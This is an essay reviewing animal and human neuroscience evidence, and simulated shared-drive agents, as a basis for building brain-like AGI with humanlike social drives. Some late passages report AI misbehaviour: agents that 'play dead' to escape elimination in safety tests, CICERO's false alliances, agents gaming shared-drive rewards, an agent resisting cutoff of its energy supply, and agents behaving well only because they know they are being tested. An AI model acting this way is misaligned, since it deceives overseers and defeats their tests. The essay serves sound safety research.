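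Burke and colleagues propose that the brain learns what causes a reward by looking back, once the reward arrives, at what came before it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends this view against an experiment that seemed to favour forward prediction. It argues that animals may treat different cues for the same reward as the same cue, which would explain the result without forward prediction.

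New evidence also supports the older view. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, stimulated one type of striatal neuron in untrained mice with seven patterns of light. Dopamine neurons responded much as the temporal-difference formula predicts, with a burst when the stimulation began and a dip when it ended. The wiring seems to compute the difference between one moment's value and the next before the mouse has learned the task. Both findings could be right if a circuit computes temporal-difference errors but how much an animal learns from each one depends on how rare rewards are.

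Byrnes's theory could hold however this dispute is resolved, because it requires a signal that trains the cortex but doesn't depend on a particular formula for that signal. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* is harder to reconcile with the theory. In three experiments, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which cues. The rats linked the cues to the events, but the cues didn't become valuable in themselves. If dopamine mainly helps animals learn what leads to what, something else must make the outcomes attractive.

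### Rats that wanted what had disgusted them

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that dopamine makes rewards and the cues for them attractive, which they call "wanting". Partly because of what animals could still do after losing their dopamine, they argued that it is responsible for neither pleasure, which they call "liking", nor learning about rewards.

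Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal could suddenly want something it had only ever disliked. They used 12 rats. Whenever one metal lever appeared, a tube put salt water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

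After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected drugs that imitate the body's signals of a salt shortage, which laboratory rats almost never experience. The next day, they presented the lever without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80% of them also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their salt levels had recovered, the rats were no longer attracted to the salt lever.

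An agent that had only stored a value for the lever would have kept avoiding it until it had tasted the salt again and liked it. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt and worked out afresh how good salt would be. Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which in simplified form is

attraction = r + log κ + γV(s′)

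where r is the reward the rat learned to expect, κ (kappa) depends on the present state of its body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. In the rat's normal state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stands. Suppose r is −2 and nothing of value comes next. If a salt shortage raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the lever's attraction rises from −2 to 1. The formula describes the reversal without explaining why the shortage raises κ for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever.

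Byrnes's Thought Assessors could explain this result. A learned predictor could signal that a salty taste is coming, and an innate circuit that monitors the body's salt could determine whether that signal counts as good or bad. Engineers who copied only the rat's learned values would miss the innate circuit's role, and so would a machine that watched the rats for a week and inferred that they hated the lever.

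This kind of recalculation may not extend to deliberate choices. In earlier experiments, rats short of salt had to taste it again in that state before they would take actions that had previously brought them salt. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. The role of dopamine is also uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, did not affect salt appetite.

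### Cells for parenting, attack and hunger

If innate drives come from the hypothalamus, stimulating the right cells there should change what an animal tries to do. Virgin male mice often kill pups, but they stop after living with a pregnant female until she gives birth, according to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons at the front of the hypothalamus that contain the molecule galanin and become active during parental care. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that destroying these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes, and stimulating them stopped virgin males from attacking pups.

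The galanin cells control only part of parenting. *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour* reports that stimulating them made mice retrieve and groom pups but had no effect on other parental behaviour. Preventing attacks on pups also doesn't necessarily lead to care. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* reports that silencing a different group of hypothalamic cells in virgin males made fewer of them attack pups, an effect that lasted at least a day. The males didn't become more parental, though, and were just as aggressive towards adult intruders.

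David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology found an attack site less than a millimetre long in another part of the hypothalamus. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* recounts that stimulating this site made mice attack males, females and even inanimate objects, and that silencing it reduced their attacks. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* summarizes work in which weak stimulation of one cell type there made mice mount other mice, stronger stimulation made them mount and attack, and the strongest made them attack without mounting.

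Hunger has a similar arrangement. One group of cells in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, promotes eating and a neighbouring group suppresses it.

### Cells that track the need for company

Dulac's laboratory has since found two groups of cells involved in the need for company. Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice from their cagemates for up to five days (*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, 2025). The longer the mice had been apart, the more time they spent together when they met again. After five days apart, an hour of company was enough to satisfy the need.

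One group of cells was active while a mouse was alone and the other when it had company. The company cells connect directly to the isolation cells and probably inhibit them. Liu and colleagues tested both groups:

| What the researchers did | Mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turned on the isolation cells in mice that lived in a group | 10 | They sought more contact |
| Turned on the isolation cells whenever a mouse entered one chamber | 8 | They avoided that chamber |
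| Turned off the isolation cells before a reunion | 8 | They sought less contact |
| Turned on the company cells after isolation | 6 | They sought less contact |
| Turned on the company cells whenever a mouse entered one chamber | 7 | They preferred that chamber |
| Turned off the company cells during a reunion | 8 | They did not seek more contact |

The last result doesn't fit the simplest account, in which the company cells alone signal that a mouse has had enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some of the cells or that mice have other ways of becoming satisfied.

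Mice seem to detect company mainly by touch. A perforated divider let some mice hear and smell their cagemates but not touch them. After three days, they were as eager for contact as mice that had been alone. Isolated mice sought less contact with other mice after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, while a bare tunnel made no difference. Soft touch inhibited more than 90% of the recorded isolation cells.

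The cloth tunnel substituted for another mouse, just as the photograph substituted for a real smile in the care robot example. Touch was a reliable sign of another mouse during evolution because mice seldom encountered soft tunnels. An AGI could search for such substitutes or make them, so copying the circuit without improving its detectors would be risky.

### When a switch is also a motive

When the light makes a mouse attack an inanimate object, it may be triggering only the movements of an attack and not a desire to hurt. If the cells produce a motive, the mouse should also look for chances to attack. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attack site drives mice to seek fights as well as to fight, which suggests more than a reflex.

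The evidence is better for the isolation cells. Mice found the activity of these cells unpleasant. Stimulating the cells with light before a reunion made the mice seek more contact once reunited, in proportion to how long the stimulation had lasted. The effect continued after the light was off, whereas a reflex would have stopped.

But the parts of this motive can occur separately. When Liu and colleagues stimulated only the isolation cells' connections to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant emotions, mice avoided the place where they had been stimulated but didn't become more sociable. Stimulating the connections to the arcuate nucleus made them eat less, with no sign that they disliked the stimulation. An engineer who copied only the unpleasant feeling might build a machine that disliked being alone but did nothing to find company.

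The result also depends on how the cells are turned off. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* examines cells in the same region that become active when isolated female mice meet another female. Temporarily silencing the cells reduced investigation, calls and mounting. Destroying them reduced mounting but left investigation and calls unchanged, perhaps because other cells took over. Such experiments can show that certain cells cause a behaviour under certain conditions, but not that those cells are its only source.

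A motive in this sense is still much less than a value. People apply their values to new situations, and sometimes act on those values when they would rather not. A mouse can seek company after a light goes on without being able to do either of these things.

### From mice to people

In *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, Byrnes points out that researchers have been as successful in finding small groups of cells for parenting and sociability in the rodent hypothalamus as for aggression. He fully expects the same to be true in humans.

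Studies of other animals provide some support. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* reports that researchers have triggered attacks in rats, cats and monkeys by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, although the current also affects nerve fibres that only pass through it. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there, but these regions also run the body, which may itself require many cell types.

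Marblestone's best example comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memory. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal. An innate drive can therefore reward an animal for meeting a standard it has learned, as Byrnes thinks human social drives do. However, the standard for a song is much simpler than one for good conduct.

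The details of social drives vary even among closely related animals. Liu and colleagues found that some strains of mice barely reacted to isolation while others reacted strongly, and one strain that reacted moderately showed no preference for the cloth tunnel. In *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking*, stimulating hypothalamic oxytocin cells made male voles that already cared for pups retrieve them sooner, but it had no effect on females. Humans probably have hypothalamic cells that influence parenting too, but experiments on mice can't show how strongly those cells affect people or what activates them.

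Fairness is even further from what these experiments studied. A fair person may give up something for a stranger because a rule requires it, whereas parenting cells respond to pups and isolation cells to a lack of touch. Byrnes's theory doesn't require cells for fairness, because it holds that people learn to value fairness through sympathy and the wish for approval. The relevant test is then whether an animal has cells that reward it for being thought well of, and finding cells that make a mouse want company doesn't show that it does.

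The rodent experiments also don't compare these hypothalamic circuits with the cortex, so evolutionary psychologists who believe in innate cortical modules could accept all these circuits and still hold that some human motives begin elsewhere. To test Byrnes's stronger claim, researchers would have to remove an innate circuit before an animal had learned from it and see whether the motive ever developed. The galanin experiments come close, because virgin females attacked pups after those cells were destroyed, while females that had already mated did not. Perhaps the mated females had learned to value pups and no longer needed the circuit, but mating and pregnancy could also have changed other cells that prevent attacks.

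## Human evidence from brain damage, brain scans and twins

Researchers can rarely switch cells in a human brain on and off as they do in mice, so they study people who lack part of the brain, scan people's brains, and compare relatives.

### Living without a cerebellum

The cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, but a few people are born without one. Michigan Public's *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role In Thought And Emotion* (2015) describes one of them, Jonathan Keleher, who at 33 lived on his own and had an office job. His speech was distinctive, his walk was slightly awkward, and he couldn't ride a bicycle. He gave up driving after wrecking his father's car at a busy intersection, where too much was happening at once.

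*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She couldn't stand unaided until she was 4 or walk until she was 7, and she never went to school. As an adult she had a mild intellectual disability and an unsteady walk, but she was married and had a daughter. Yu and colleagues counted nine living cases, including hers. Three had normal mental development, and only one had a completely normal neurological examination.

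Nine people are too few to establish what usually happens. Doctors most often discover the condition at autopsy, and many children who have it are severely disabled, so the adults in the literature may be unusually fortunate. But mild cases may also be missed, because someone with mild symptoms might never have a brain scan.

Fiez and Stoodley (2024) report in *Small but Mighty* that every well-studied case of a person without a cerebellum involved problems with both movement and thinking, such as late walking, slurred speech, delayed language or poor results at school. They use the term "neuromyth" for some writers' claim that such people can have no impairment at all. Constantin notes in *What does the Cerebellum Do Anyway?* that many people without a cerebellum nevertheless lived independently and had jobs.

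Byrnes uses such cases to argue that engineers could leave out the cerebellum. They show that a person can talk, work and raise a child without one, but they are weaker evidence that an AGI without one could meet his much higher standard. Jeremy Schmahmann, the neurologist who studies Keleher, thinks the cerebellum refines what other parts of the brain do: "It doesn't make things. It makes things better." An AGI without that refinement might be generally intelligent but bad at anything that needs speed and precision.

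It might also learn slowly. Fiez and Stoodley suggest that the cerebellum helps people learn from far fewer examples than a language model needs, by predicting what will happen and correcting the prediction afterwards. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) reports on a 26-year-old woman without a cerebellum who had a poor sense of time and did not learn to move in response to a signal. If Fiez and Stoodley are right, engineers who left out the cerebellum would have to supply much more data or find another way for the machine to learn quickly.

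Keleher's history also bears on learning from scratch. Schmahmann says Keleher trained other areas of his brain to do the cerebellum's usual work, which is easier to explain if those areas are flexible learners. The training took decades and required special education, speech therapy and physical therapy.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of the brain's two hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain*, scanned six adults who had this operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. On tests with an average score of 100, the six scored between 91 and 118 for verbal comprehension and between 72 and 95 for perceptual skills.

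Researchers compared scans of each person's remaining hemisphere with scans of the same hemisphere in 1,482 healthy people. In a healthy brain, the activity of certain groups of regions, called networks, rises and falls together, even at rest. These networks were intact in the patients, but the links between them were unusually strong. In five of the six patients, the average link was stronger than in at least 90% of the healthy people. The stronger links may be how the remaining half of the brain makes up for the missing half, but six patients are too few to establish that.

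Kliemann and colleagues chose patients who were doing well. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) gives preliminary results for 35 patients, whose IQs ranged from 42 to 98. The average was 81 for those who had lost the right hemisphere and 63 for those who had lost the left. Paul left out patients who couldn't speak, so the average for all patients is probably lower. In a related study, teenage and adult patients rated their own everyday abilities above average, but people who knew them reported impairments, especially in practical matters such as looking after a home. *The spectrum of long-term cognitive and functional outcome after hemispherectomy in childhood* (van Schooneveld and Braun) found that outcomes ranged from almost total dependence to a reasonably independent life.

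The missing hemisphere may not be the main cause of the low scores. These patients had severe epilepsy, often for years, and Paul found greater impairment in those whose seizures began earlier. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a review of people who lost one hemisphere before birth, cites a study of 71 children whose abilities changed little after the operation. It also finds that people born with only one hemisphere seldom have severe intellectual disability, and concludes that one hemisphere connected to an apparently intact brainstem is enough for higher thought.

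An AGI might therefore need much less computing power than a full copy of the cortex would. But one hemisphere still has visual, hearing, prefrontal and other areas, so these cases are better evidence of how much cortex a mind needs than of which kinds it could do without. All these people also kept their brainstem, so their cases can't show whether a mind could develop without the innate drives that Byrnes places there and in the hypothalamus.

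### Wanting company and knowing how to behave

Keleher told his interviewer, "I've always been more into people than anything else." Yet he had to be taught how to behave around people and how to show emotion, which most children pick up without lessons. His sister calls him a great listener but says he doesn't have the deeper conversations that close friendships depend on. He seems to have had the social drive without the usual skills. This is consistent with Byrnes's theory, in which social drives and social skills are in different parts of the brain.

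In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes the reverse case, high-functioning sociopaths. He writes that he has known a couple of them very well, and that they understood science, language and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. In his view, such people can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but have no wish to act on the answers. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence despite very different social instincts, so he concludes that no social instinct is essential to general intelligence.

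A couple of acquaintances are weak evidence for a claim about brain circuits. Byrnes also thinks that sociopaths have some social instincts, because they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. None of his examples lacks social drives altogether, and he accepts that a learner may need an innate drive to attend to human faces and speech. So the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a person can become very capable without ordinary compassion.

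Even that person grew up among people who had it, and inherited language, schooling and science that others had cooperated to create. No one knows whether a society made up entirely of sociopaths could have created these. The answer matters more for a population of AGIs that had to work together than for a single AGI trained on human knowledge.

Callous behaviour can also have several causes. An innate circuit might fail to produce a reward when a friend is happy. Or the circuit might work normally, but the cortex might fail to learn which situations make a friend happy, or fail to bring the friend to mind when making a plan. In the second case, if engineers copied the brain and tried to correct the machine's callousness by strengthening the innate drive, they would be changing the wrong part.

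Damage to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, can help separate these causes because it can leave the hypothalamus and brainstem intact. If Byrnes's theory is right, the age at injury should matter. Someone injured as an adult has had years to learn from the innate drives, so they should still know what other people expect, even if that knowledge no longer guides their plans. Someone injured in infancy might never acquire that knowledge. But an early injury can also disrupt schooling, friendships and family life, any of which could separately affect the person's conduct.

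People who have lost a whole hemisphere are missing half of the prefrontal cortex, along with much else. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, tested four such adults. Three had lost the right hemisphere, which many researchers consider more important for understanding emotion. None of the four was consistently impaired on social or emotional tests. They joined in small talk and laughed at jokes, although all reported some everyday difficulty, such as having few friends or misreading body language.

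The four also watched a short animated film in the scanner. One brain network normally responds when viewers think about a character's beliefs and feelings, and another when they think about the character's bodily pain. Both networks appeared in the remaining hemisphere and were about as distinct as in healthy people. Byrnes would expect this, since the innate circuits survived and the remaining cortex could learn what it needed. Believers in innate cortical modules could reply that each hemisphere has its own copy of the modules. The film also tested whether a brain responds differently to a character's pain and beliefs, which a sociopath's brain might do too.

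### What a scanner can reveal about value

Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds. Researchers can look for a common signal of value by scanning people while they choose between different kinds of reward. In Byrnes's model, the brain gives every thought a single valence, so some signal should rise with the value of food, money and company alike.

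Such a signal would be easy to misread. People pay more attention to things they care about, so a region that tracked only attention would also respond to good food and money. Painful outcomes help distinguish value from attention, because they should lower a value signal but raise an attention signal. Even a real value signal wouldn't show whether someone wants money for itself or for what it buys.

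Explaining differences between people is harder still. Suppose activity in some brain region has a true correlation of 0.1 with how kind people are, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a study of 25 people, chance typically shifts the measured correlation by about 0.2 in either direction, enough to reverse its sign. The result counts as statistically significant only if it is above about 0.4, so any study of this size that detected the effect would overestimate it by a factor of at least four.

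Researchers would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and about 3,100 for a correlation of 0.05. Case studies don't need large samples to show that something is possible. For example, one person who speaks without a cerebellum is enough to show that speech doesn't require one.

The choice of analysis also matters. Kliemann and colleagues divided the cortex into 400 small areas grouped into seven networks, using a widely accepted map that they note is not the only one. Researchers who drew the borders elsewhere or corrected differently for head movements might reach a different conclusion from the same scans. A company that trained an AI on brain data would build those choices into the machine's model of what people value.

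### Checking the findings before building on them

In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron proposed that researchers repeat the key studies of human values before anyone relies on them to design AI. They were responding to projects that had found very low replication rates in several sciences. Since nobody can repeat every study, they would start with "linchpin" findings, on which much other work depends. Researchers would nominate candidates on a shared website and debate them until they agreed on what to test.

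Their first candidates come from the study of emotion, which puts Sarma and Hay's own proposal in question because it relies on Panksepp's list of mammalian emotions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct emotions through social inference, and that much of the older research rests on doubtful interpretations. If she is right, a machine that started with Panksepp's list would have a mistaken account of emotion, which it might not correct by watching people.

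Sarma and colleagues also describe a theory that traces human sociability to the helplessness of infants. Babies depend on other people to keep their bodies' internal conditions stable, so they have to predict what those people will do, and making these predictions shapes their sense of self. A machine that had never depended on anybody would lack that experience, even if engineers had copied human drives into it correctly.

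Repeating experiments won't settle every dispute of this kind, and Sarma and colleagues suggest workshops and special journal issues for disagreements about theory. Byrnes's proposal would depend mainly on the neurons that mark someone as a friend, which no one has discovered yet. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* argues that an AI needn't copy human drives exactly, and that the right values for a machine may differ from ours. Neuroscientists would then have less to get right, but engineers who leave something out still need to know what it does.

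### What twins can say about upbringing

Byrnes cites twin and adoption research to argue that innate drives matter more than upbringing. The usual calculation relies on the fact that identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In its simplest form,

similarity of identical twins = genes + shared home

similarity of fraternal twins = ½ genes + shared home

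Suppose scores on a personality test correlate at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. The difference, 0.25, is half the effect of genes, so genes account for 50% of the differences between people and the shared home for none. The other 50% comes from experiences the twins didn't share, chance, and errors in the test. If the fraternal correlation were 0.35 instead, genes would account for 30% and the shared home for 20%.

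The twin method assumes that parents and others treat fraternal twins as similarly as they treat identical ones. Adoption studies provide a check, because any resemblance between unrelated children raised together comes from their shared home, unless agencies placed similar children together.

Homes may have considerable power to shape people even when the shared home accounts for little of the variance in a trait. Suppose that differences between homes contribute 1 unit of variance to a kindness score and everything else contributes 24. The shared home then accounts for 1/25 of the variance, or 4%. If researchers include homes from a much wider range of cultures, so that the homes differ five times as much, the homes contribute 25 units, because variance grows with the square of the difference. The shared home then accounts for 25/49, or 51%, even though each home affects its children as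 before.

Most families in such research come from a narrow range of cultures, and few adoption agencies knowingly place a child in a dangerous home. An AGI's training could differ from all the childhoods studied far more than those childhoods differ from each other.

Genes can also act through the environment. If sociable identical twins both seek out friends who reward kindness, the calculation counts the resulting kindness as genetic, even though neither twin would have become as kind without those friends. An AGI could seek out similar company only if its designers made it available.

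Another limitation of twin studies is that they explain why some people are kinder than others, while an engineer needs to know why nearly everyone is kind at all. If every child inherited exactly the same drive for sympathy, it would add nothing to the differences between people, and a twin study would give it a heritability of zero.

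## Computer experiments with brain-derived rewards and brain data

Programmers can test what a drive does by training one copy of a software agent with the drive and another without it, then comparing the two. Nobody can do this with a person, who can't be raised again without the drive. Some researchers build simulated agents whose rewards imitate animal drives. Others adjust existing AI models using brain recordings or ideas from brain research.

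### Rewards computed from bodily needs

In most reinforcement learning, an event earns the same reward every time, but an animal's reward depends on the state of its body. Keramati and Gutkin expressed this as a formula in 2011 and developed it further in 2014. In simplified notation, as Yoshida and Man explain in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), it is

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

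where the drive measures how far the body is from its ideal state, called the set point, and β (beta) is a scaling constant.

If β is 1 and the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, an animal that is four glasses of water short has a drive of 16. The first glass lowers the drive to 9, for a reward of 7. The fourth glass gives a reward of only 1, and a fifth would give −1. The formula can also explain why salt is more rewarding to a rat that lacks it, but it doesn't explain how the rat knows this before tasting the salt.

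*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that drives of this kind could make a machine safer. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips converts the whole world into them. An agent with bodily drives would get less and less reward as it made more paperclips. But an agent that wants to keep its energy at the set point also has a reason to stockpile fuel and to stop anyone from cutting off its supply.

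### Agents that share a partner's hunger

Yoshida and Man used the formula to study when one agent will feed another. They based their simplest task on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step, and only food restores it. The trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

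An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some versions, the Possessor's total drive also includes half of the Partner's:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Suppose the Possessor is high, the Partner is low and β is 1. Passing the food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, which adds 1.47 to the Possessor's reward. It also exposes the Possessor to a 10% chance of running low, which subtracts 0.29 on average. Passing is therefore worth about 1.18, while eating is worth nothing. Without the shared term, passing is worth −0.29, so the Possessor should always eat. If both agents are low, eating is worth 2.94 and passing 1.47, so even an agent with the shared term feeds itself first.

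Yoshida and Man trained agents under four conditions, 20 times each:

| Does the Possessor see the Partner's energy? | Does it share the Partner's drive? | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | It passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | It passed food mainly when the Partner was low |

The sharing agents kept both themselves and their partners alive much longer. The same happened when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and in an open field where both agents could move but either might have an accident that left it unable to move. Selfish pairs in the field didn't learn to help each other, even though either agent might later need rescuing itself.

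In these tasks, the Possessor read the Partner's energy directly from the simulation, which no real animal can do. Yoshida and Man then gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that its body produced from its energy level. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same rule to the Partner. In the corridor, pairs survived about 2,100 to 2,800 steps if the Possessor shared the drive it inferred, and about 350 if it only observed the Partner. Possessors that shared the drive but used an untrained rule still kept the pair alive for 1,100 to 1,600 steps, so some of the help didn't depend on reading the Partner correctly.

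This resembles Byrnes's proposal that people represent others' feelings with their own capacity for feeling. It works here because the two agents have identical bodies. A machine couldn't learn what a human frown means by studying its own hardware, so designers would have to teach it from human data.

### An agent small enough to take apart

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) reproduced the result with a hand-built agent whose calculations can all be inspected. The agent's distress is how far its energy falls below the set point. It adds the partner's distress, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), to its own. It then chooses the action with the best predicted effect on its own internal state. No separate term rewards it for the partner's welfare.

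In a one-step task, the agent starts with energy of 0.55 and one piece of food, and its partner starts with energy of 0.20. The agent gives the food away only if λ is above about 0.91. When λ is 0.95, the agent ends with 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner ends with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a longer task, an agent with a shared drive fetched food from one end of a corridor, carried it past a hazard and handed it over at the other end.

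Sanyal then damaged the agent in selected ways. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the partner's distress or replaced the partner's true energy with a wrong value. It still helped after a sham operation that changed nothing.

The agent's circumstances mattered as much as its drive. When living and moving used little energy, the agent in the corridor helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1. When they used more, it did not help at any of them. Designers therefore can't choose a weight in one environment and assume it will produce the same kindness in another.

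The finding that observation alone changes nothing is less informative than it sounds, because the design of both experiments makes it expected. Sanyal acknowledges that when λ is zero, the partner's state cannot affect this agent's choices. Yoshida and Man similarly show, before running their experiment, that a Possessor without the shared drive should always eat. Both experiments illustrate Byrnes's claim that an agent can know about suffering without wanting to end it, but they can't show that human brains work this way.

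The two experiments do show that a simple reward for another's wellbeing can produce a series of helpful steps that nobody programmed individually. The shared drive is a crude version of Sympathy Reward, and neither includes anything like Approval Reward.

### Loopholes in a shared drive

The drive formula prevents an agent from learning to cause distress in order to earn the reward for relieving it. If the agent injures its partner and raises the shared drive by 10, it loses 10 points. Healing the partner on the next step earns 10, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 9, so the agent ends up 1 point worse off. If designers rewarded relief but left out the penalty for harm, the agent would gain 9 points each time and learn to injure its partner over and over.

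Other loopholes remain. If the partner's distress counted only while the partner was in sight, the agent could earn as much reward by walking away as by helping. An agent that judged distress from expressions might change the partner's expression without relieving its hunger.

Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave their agents a way to leave the partner or fake its expression, so their experiments can't show whether an agent wants its partner to be well or only wants to stop sensing distress.

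AI systems without brain-derived rewards have exploited tests and goals that their designers thought were sound. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) mentions agents that learned to "play dead" in safety tests, pretending to be inactive so that the testers wouldn't eliminate them. It also describes how CICERO, which Meta designed to cooperate and negotiate in the board game Diplomacy, formed false alliances. Taking a reward from biology doesn't remove this problem, because a copied drive still responds to signs of what the designers care about.

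### Raising agents in a sealed world

Jacob Cannell's proposal, which he set out in 2022 in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, is much more ambitious. He would raise brain-like agents in a simulated society and keep the designs that turned out both capable and altruistic. An agent would develop in four stages:

1. It starts with a selfish drive for "empowerment", meaning influence over its own future. Formally, this is the amount of information that its actions carry about what it will observe later. The drive gives it a reason to explore and learn.
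2. Living among other agents, it learns to predict what they want.
3. A crude built-in detector for other agents' goals finds the learned neurons that represent those goals, because the two tend to be active at the same time. Cannell calls this "correlation-guided proxy matching". It does a similar job to Byrnes's Thought Assessors.
4. The goals of others gradually replace the agent's selfish drive, so that as an adult it tries to empower them.

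Developers could train a few agents, find the circuit that had come to represent other agents' goals, and build a trimmed copy of it into the next generation. This copy would serve as the detector in the third stage, so developers wouldn't have to design one by hand.

The sealed simulation, or "simbox", is meant to keep the test safe and its results reliable. The agents would live in a world with magic instead of technology and have no concept of a computer. In the riskiest cases, almost nothing but their scores would leave the simulation. An agent that knew it was in a test could behave well just to pass. Cannell also wants to avoid worlds whose inhabitants believe in divine judgement after death, since they might be good only for the reward.

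Cannell says that agents raised this way learn other agents' values "for free", because they have to predict those agents. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they want, so Cannell's agent could devote itself to the wrong goals. He hopes to avoid some of this difficulty by having the agent give people more power to pursue whatever they want.

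*Blog post review*, a response on LessWrong, raises practical problems. A simulated village might be large enough to reveal a psychopath, but developers would need a larger society, and so more computing power, to learn how an agent treats outsiders. The reviewer adds that evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the innate nudges behind human altruism, so finding substitutes by trial and error could require a prohibitive number of simulations.

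Cannell replied that large populations needn't be much more expensive to run. He estimated that one high-end graphics chip has roughly enough processing power for a human-level mind but far too little memory, so it makes sense to run many agents that share most of their memory. The reviewer remained sceptical. Sharing memory would also weaken the test, since an agent's treatment of near-copies of itself is poor evidence of how it would treat strangers, let alone humans.

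The reviewer accepts that the pursuit of empowerment explains over 95% of human activity but doubts that this is close enough. Someone who gives up a powerful job to look after a parent may not want a machine that keeps trying to restore their influence. Another worry is that agents with humanlike altruism would also want to look good, as humans do, and would therefore mislead people about how well the agents were serving them.

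Current AI development also makes Cannell's method harder to apply. Cannell's agents must not know about computers or simulations, but language models learn about both from their training text. If engineers use a language model as a component of brain-like AGI, as the reply to Byrnes mentioned earlier predicts, the machine will know from the start that people test AIs in simulations. The method would suit only a machine that learned everything inside the simbox.

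### What the NeuroAI roadmap recommends

Mineault and colleagues review eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, and have revised their survey since its first release in 2024. They are cautious about the routes that bear most directly on values:

| Route | What it might provide | The survey's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI on brain data | Concepts and judgements closer to human ones | Gains in vision, little work on language, and no clear demonstration of a safety benefit |
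| Inferring the brain's reward functions | Human-like goals without aggression or power-seeking | Promising, but current methods can't identify the functions, and data on innate rewards are scarce |
| An evolutionary curriculum | Skills and social habits learned in the order in which animals evolved them | Large expected benefits, with a plan for testing them |
| Simulating the brain in biological detail | A working copy of a human mind | Probably many years away and very inefficient |
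| Studying AI with neuroscience methods | Better ways to check what an AI is doing | Useful, but AI researchers may already have adopted many of the best ideas |

The remaining routes are copying the brain's sensory systems, simulating both the brains and bodies of animals, and building AI on theories of human thought. The survey praises Byrnes's programme as a synthesis but doesn't assess it separately, because it overlaps with other routes.

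The evolutionary curriculum partly resembles Cannell's plan. Agents would first learn to move, then to deal with predators and prey, and later to cooperate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* illustrates the advantage of a curriculum with a search of 20 yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination means exploring about a million paths. If researchers know four waypoints, they can divide the search into five stages of four choices. Each stage has 16 paths, so the total is 80.

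The saving depends on researchers recognizing when an agent has reached each waypoint. They can easily see whether an agent has learned to walk, but it is much harder to tell real cooperation from a convincing imitation. An agent that passed a waypoint by imitation would carry that flaw into every later stage.

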